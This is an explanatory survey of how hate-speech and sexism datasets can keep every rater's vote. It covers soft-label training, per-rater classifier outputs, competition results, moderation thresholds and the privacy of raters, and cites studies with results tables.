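### Publishing raw votes

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on learning from disagreement, with four datasets on hate speech, misogyny and other abuse. The organisers put all four into one format that lists, for each post, every vote, an identifier for each rater, the share of votes for each label and the majority label.

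Rater identifiers matter because a share of votes does not show who cast them. In the running example, raters A and B disagree on 100 posts and each votes "hate" on 50 of them, so the share of "hate" votes is 0.5 on each post. If A had cast all 100 "hate" votes, the shares would still be 0.5, but A would clearly be the stricter rater.

In one of the competition's datasets, three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. Whenever all three members of one group disagreed with all three members of the other, it was the immigrants who had chosen "hate". Such a tweet has a soft label of 0.5, the same as a tweet whose three "hate" votes came from both groups.

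Publishing the individual votes adds almost nothing to the cost of labelling, but according to *Dealing with Disagreements*, most datasets with several votes per post contain only the majority labels or the vote percentages.

### Training on soft labels

A classifier gives each label a probability, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a measure of how far those probabilities are from a target. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

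loss = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the classifier's probability for label k and qₖ is the target. With a majority label, often called a hard label, the target is 1 for the winning label and 0 for the others. With a soft label, the target is the share of votes. If two raters choose "hate" and one chooses "not hate", and p is the classifier's probability of "hate", then:

loss = −(2/3) ln p − (1/3) ln(1 − p)

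| Classifier's probability of "hate" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.54 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain, but with the soft label it is lowest when the classifier predicts 67 per cent, the share of raters who chose that label, and rises steeply above that.

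The lowest possible loss here is 0.64 instead of 0, because the raters disagreed. Cross-entropy scores therefore cannot be compared across datasets with different amounts of disagreement. Some researchers subtract the minimum, which gives a measure called KL divergence. The minimum depends only on the votes, so subtracting it does not change what the classifier learns.

Developers can get the same effect by training the classifier on three copies of the post, two labelled "hate" and one "not hate", because the average loss over the copies equals the soft-label loss. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites an extensive 2025 study in which these two simple methods outperformed more complex ones.

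### Comparing a classifier with individual raters

*Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2022) applied the copying method to more than 180,000 English and Italian YouTube comments and Slovenian tweets. Two trained raters labelled each item as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. The team kept both labels for training and testing, so it could use the same measure for a classifier's agreement with the raters and the raters' agreement with each other.

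| Dataset | Agreement between raters | α between raters | α between classifier and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English YouTube | 78% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Italian YouTube | 78% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Slovenian Twitter | 79% | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Even trained, reliable raters disagreed on about 20 per cent of items. Kralj Novak and colleagues conclude that agreement between raters limits how well a classifier can do, and that their own classifier had little room for improvement overall. But a classifier can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. If 80 per cent of a pool would call a post hateful, a classifier that always answers "hate" agrees with a random rater 80 per cent of the time, while two random raters agree 68 per cent of the time.

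The classifiers did worse than the raters on the violent class, however. Their F1 was only 0.26 to 0.39, while the raters' F1 with each other was between 0.55 and 0.62. The team blames a shortage of violent examples. It did not train a classifier on majority labels, so the results do not show whether keeping both votes helped.

### One output per rater

A classifier can also predict each rater's vote separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* tested this on the 86,529 votes that 18 raters cast for the Gab Hate Corpus. Its main design, called multi-task, works as follows:

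1. The language model BERT converts a post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each of the 18 raters has a separate output layer, which turns these numbers into the probability that this rater would choose "hate".
3. During training, only the layers of raters who labelled the post count towards the loss. All the votes adjust the shared part.
4. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 votes, and the majority of the predictions becomes its label.

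The team compared this with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels and with two other per-rater designs. One trained 18 complete models, and the other used a single output layer with 18 outputs. Precision is the share of "hate" predictions that match the majority label, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model finds:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
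| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 min |
| 18 separate models | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 min |
| One layer, 18 outputs | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 22.8 min |
| 18 layers (multi-task) | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 min |

The multi-task model scored 2.2 points higher in F1 than the ordinary classifier and took two minutes longer to train. The result is fairly solid, because the team repeated five-fold cross-validation five times and the multi-task scores hardly varied. Some of the gain may come from the models' cut-offs for labelling a post hateful. The ordinary classifier labelled about 1.4 times as many posts hateful as the raters' majority did, so a stricter cut-off might have raised its F1.

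The method needs many votes from each rater. The same team tried it on Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for six emotions, and it beat the ordinary classifier on only two of the six. After the team removed everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four, though the scores still overlapped. Giving each rater a separate layer becomes impractical for crowds of thousands, so the team suggests grouping raters who vote alike and giving each group a layer.

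### Graded labels

A project can turn the number of votes for a label into an ordered scale. For *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology and European law whether 100 hateful tweets were open to prosecution in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. They labelled a tweet "prosecutable" if all three thought it was, "likely" if two did, "unlikely" if one did, and "not prosecutable" if none did.

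| Law | Prosecutable | Likely | Unlikely | Not prosecutable | Average κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

A majority vote would have marked 20 tweets as prosecutable in Greece, 25 in Italy and 19 in the United Kingdom. Under Greek law, it would have hidden the single vote for prosecution that each of 32 other tweets received. The scale also lets developers penalize near misses less, such as predicting "likely" rather than "not prosecutable" for a prosecutable tweet.

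The names of the grades overstate what the votes show. "Likely" means that two of three people considered a tweet prosecutable, not that a prosecutor was likely to act. Agreement on the Greek cases was low (κ = 0.19), so three other experts would probably have graded many of them differently.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. One tweet demanded deportations and a wall. Two experts saw no clear racial motive, while the third considered the political climate and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre and colleagues note that the guidelines should have specified whether to consider such background. Using a graded label in these cases preserves a disagreement that a rule could have settled.

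### Accuracy on contested posts

The clearest test of whether these methods help with contested hate speech comes from *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. In HateXplain, 48.7 per cent of the training posts were contested, and 405 of the 950 contested test posts (42.6 per cent) split raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The team trained one BERT classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with an output for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the majority label:

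| Test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Agreed | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Contested | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Split between hate speech and offensive | 59.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
| Contested, majority "hate speech" | 74.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| Contested, majority "offensive" | 45.4 | 46.2 | 24.5 |

Soft labels made no significant difference on any group of contested posts. The per-rater model did best on agreed posts and worst on contested ones, and it almost halved the score on contested posts that most raters labeled offensive. Keeping every vote is therefore not enough by itself to improve results on contested posts.

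Two features of the test limit what it can show about the methods. It scores every prediction against the majority label, so a classifier that correctly predicts a two-to-one split gets no credit for the dissenting vote. The per-rater model also averages the predictions for all 106 raters, which merges the opinions it learned to separate. The paper describes an alternative in which the user chooses a panel of raters and the model predicts that panel's verdict, but HateXplain doesn't include enough information about its raters to test this approach.

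The model also had much less data on each rater than the one for the Gab Hate Corpus. HateXplain has about 46,000 training votes, so the 106 raters averaged at most 435 each, compared with about 3,800 per rater in the Gab training data.

Soft labels and separate outputs for each rater both made the classifiers less overconfident. When the classifiers misclassified posts that had split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", their average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels, and 0.50 with one output per rater.

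Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a similar pattern for sexism. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment. Classifiers trained on majority labels, on soft labels and with one output per rater all had a macro-F1 between 0.751 and 0.755 against the majority label. Their predicted share of "sexist" votes differed from the real share by an average of 25, 24 and 23.5 percentage points, respectively.

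Soft labels moved the predictions closer to the raters' votes on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones, as would happen if the classifier simply became less certain about everything. None of the classifiers reliably identified which comments were contested. When asked how many of the three raters would say yes, GPT-5.6 Terra, a large language model, ranked comments by disagreement no better than a simple word-frequency classifier on most test sets.

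Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested two methods that train a classifier on both the labels and the words that raters highlighted as their reasons, and they report that soft versions generally score better. Their results on HateXplain are mixed. Soft training brought one method's predictions closer to the raters' shares (a distance of 0.118 instead of 0.180, where 0 is a perfect match) but moved the other's slightly further away (0.139 instead of 0.125). They found no statistically significant difference between hard and soft versions on this dataset.

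On 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, the soft-label and hard-label versions differed significantly on most measures. The best soft version classified 91.8 per cent of comments correctly, compared with 90.4 per cent for the best hard one. Only two experts labelled each comment, and they agreed well (α = 0.75). The soft versions also changed how the classifiers used the highlighted words, so the gain may not come from the labels.

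### Competitions on learning with disagreement

Researchers have run three competitions, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, in which teams predict how raters' votes are divided. The first two also scored predictions of the majority label. Thirty teams entered the 2023 competition, which covered abusive language. The two best systems were trained on soft labels, but so were some of the worst, so the details of a system mattered as much as the general method. On posts where the votes were almost evenly split, the 14 best systems predicted the wrong majority label 46 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

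The 2025 edition of LeWiDi had 15 teams and covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, but not hate speech (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Teams could predict the shares of votes, the individual votes, or both. The three best systems predicted each rater's vote and calculated the shares from those predictions. Two of them gave large language models examples of a rater's earlier votes.

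Predicting individual votes was still hard when there were many raters. In the irony data, which had 506 raters, the best system got 28.9 per cent of votes wrong. Always guessing the most common label got 31.6 per cent wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show whether a system could predict a new rater's votes.

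The choice of score can change which system wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite the 2023 EXIST competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets, where the team that ranked highest on majority labels came 14th to 16th on vote shares. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for looking beyond accuracy on a single label. EXIST still used both kinds of score in 2026, according to *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026).

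### How much three votes reveal

Critics of soft labels can point out that three votes are a poor estimate of what a rater pool thinks. If 20 per cent of the pool would call a post hateful, three raters will cast no votes for "hate" 51 per cent of the time, one vote 38 per cent of the time, and two or three votes 10 per cent of the time. The soft label cannot be 0.2, because three votes allow only 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

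In training, these errors largely cancel out over many similar posts. The average soft label will be close to 0.2, whereas majority voting would label only 10 per cent of the posts hateful. A classifier trained on soft labels can therefore learn the pool's true share from posts with three votes each, if it sees enough similar ones.

Having few raters per post is a bigger problem in test data. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts that a pool of raters is evenly divided on a post. Its prediction will differ from the vote share of three raters by 25 percentage points on average, and from that of 20 raters by about 9 points. Muscato and colleagues also warn that scores based on vote shares are unstable when there are few votes.

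Kralj Novak and colleagues leave open whether to spend a limited budget on more votes per post or on more posts, and whether the answer is the same for training and test data. A project could collect three votes on most posts and 20 on each of 500 test posts, but the 10,000 test votes would be enough to label about 3,300 more posts three times each.

### From vote shares to a decision

A moderator must either remove a post or leave it up, and a soft label does neither. But a platform can turn a share into a decision once it knows how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that leaving up a hateful post is three times as harmful as removing a harmless one. If the platform treats the share s of people who would call the post hateful as the chance that it is hateful, it should remove the post when:

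3s > 1 − s, or s > 1/4

Published individual votes let each platform set its own threshold for removing a post. Suppose a platform treats the share of raters who voted "hate" as the probability that a post is hate speech. If it considers leaving hate speech up three times as harmful as wrongful removal, it would remove a post when that share exceeds 1/4, so one vote out of three is enough. For a platform that considers wrongful removal three times as harmful, the share has to exceed 3/4, so all three raters must agree. The same votes can serve both platforms, while a dataset of majority labels fixes the threshold at one half.

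The calculation assumes that the vote share reasonably approximates the chance that the post breaks the rules. This is doubtful under prescriptive guidelines, because a rater who misreads the rule does not make the post more acceptable. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* makes the related objection that scores based on vote shares measure whether predicted shares match the raters', not whether the resulting decisions are good. A platform should therefore also test its decisions using its own costs.

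Platforms could also send posts to human reviewers when a classifier predicts disagreement. *Dealing with Disagreements* supports this idea for the Gab Hate Corpus. Its model, which predicts each rater's vote, typically predicted a nearly unanimous vote when its final label was correct and a split closer to 14 to 4 when it was wrong. The spread of the predicted votes also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's confidence. A separate model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, so predicting disagreement doesn't require one output per rater.

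The Arabic study's much weaker results may come from its mix of posts. In the Gab data, hate is rare and raters disagree far more about hateful posts than about others, so a classifier can find most of the disagreement just by recognising possible hate. This works much less well in the Arabic data, where about 42 per cent of comments are sexist. A platform should test the method on its own traffic before relying on it.

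### Mistakes among the votes

Keeping every vote also keeps the slips, so a two-to-one split may only mean that one rater misread the post.

Repeated labels give a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent rather than holding different views. In the Slovenian data, raters gave the same label to a tweet twice 88 per cent of the time and agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. By the reasoning used earlier for retests, about 12 of the 21 points of disagreement would remain even if all the raters held identical views. Raters of the Arabic comments repeated their own labels 93.4 per cent of the time, and pairs of them disagreed on about 23 per cent of comments. Inconsistency therefore explains only about 7 of those 23 points, though that estimate rests on 96 repeated comments.

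The Arabic raters also averaged 98 per cent on planted comments with clear answers, yet one Moroccan rater called 33 per cent of comments sexist and another 55 per cent, so most of their disagreement probably reflects different thresholds for what counts as sexist. Without such checks, users of a dataset can't tell whether raters disagreed for this reason or made mistakes. A project that keeps every vote needs planted and repeated posts at least as much as one that takes a majority.

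Rater identifiers let users leave out a careless rater or estimate each rater's reliability from the votes. A project with prescriptive guidelines can mark votes that broke the rules instead of deleting them, and publish a corrected label beside the raw votes.

### Protecting the raters

Publishing votes with rater identifiers creates a record of each person's opinions on sensitive subjects, and a pseudonym may not hide who they are. In one dataset from the 2023 competition, three people, described in the data as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, labelled 943 Arabic tweets for sexism. Anyone who knows who worked on the project could look up how each of them voted. A per-rater model adds to the risk because it can predict how a particular person would label posts they never saw.

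*Dealing with Disagreements* recommends releasing anonymised individual votes with the raters' consent, and warns that small rater pools need particular care. A project can also give raters new identifiers in each dataset, so that nobody can link their votes across datasets, and publish personal details only as broad categories or totals.

Replacing individual identifiers with group identifiers, each shared by several raters, would protect raters better. Users could still see whether one group votes differently from another, but they could no longer identify an individual careless rater. A project could keep the full identifiers and share them only with researchers who agree not to try to identify anyone.
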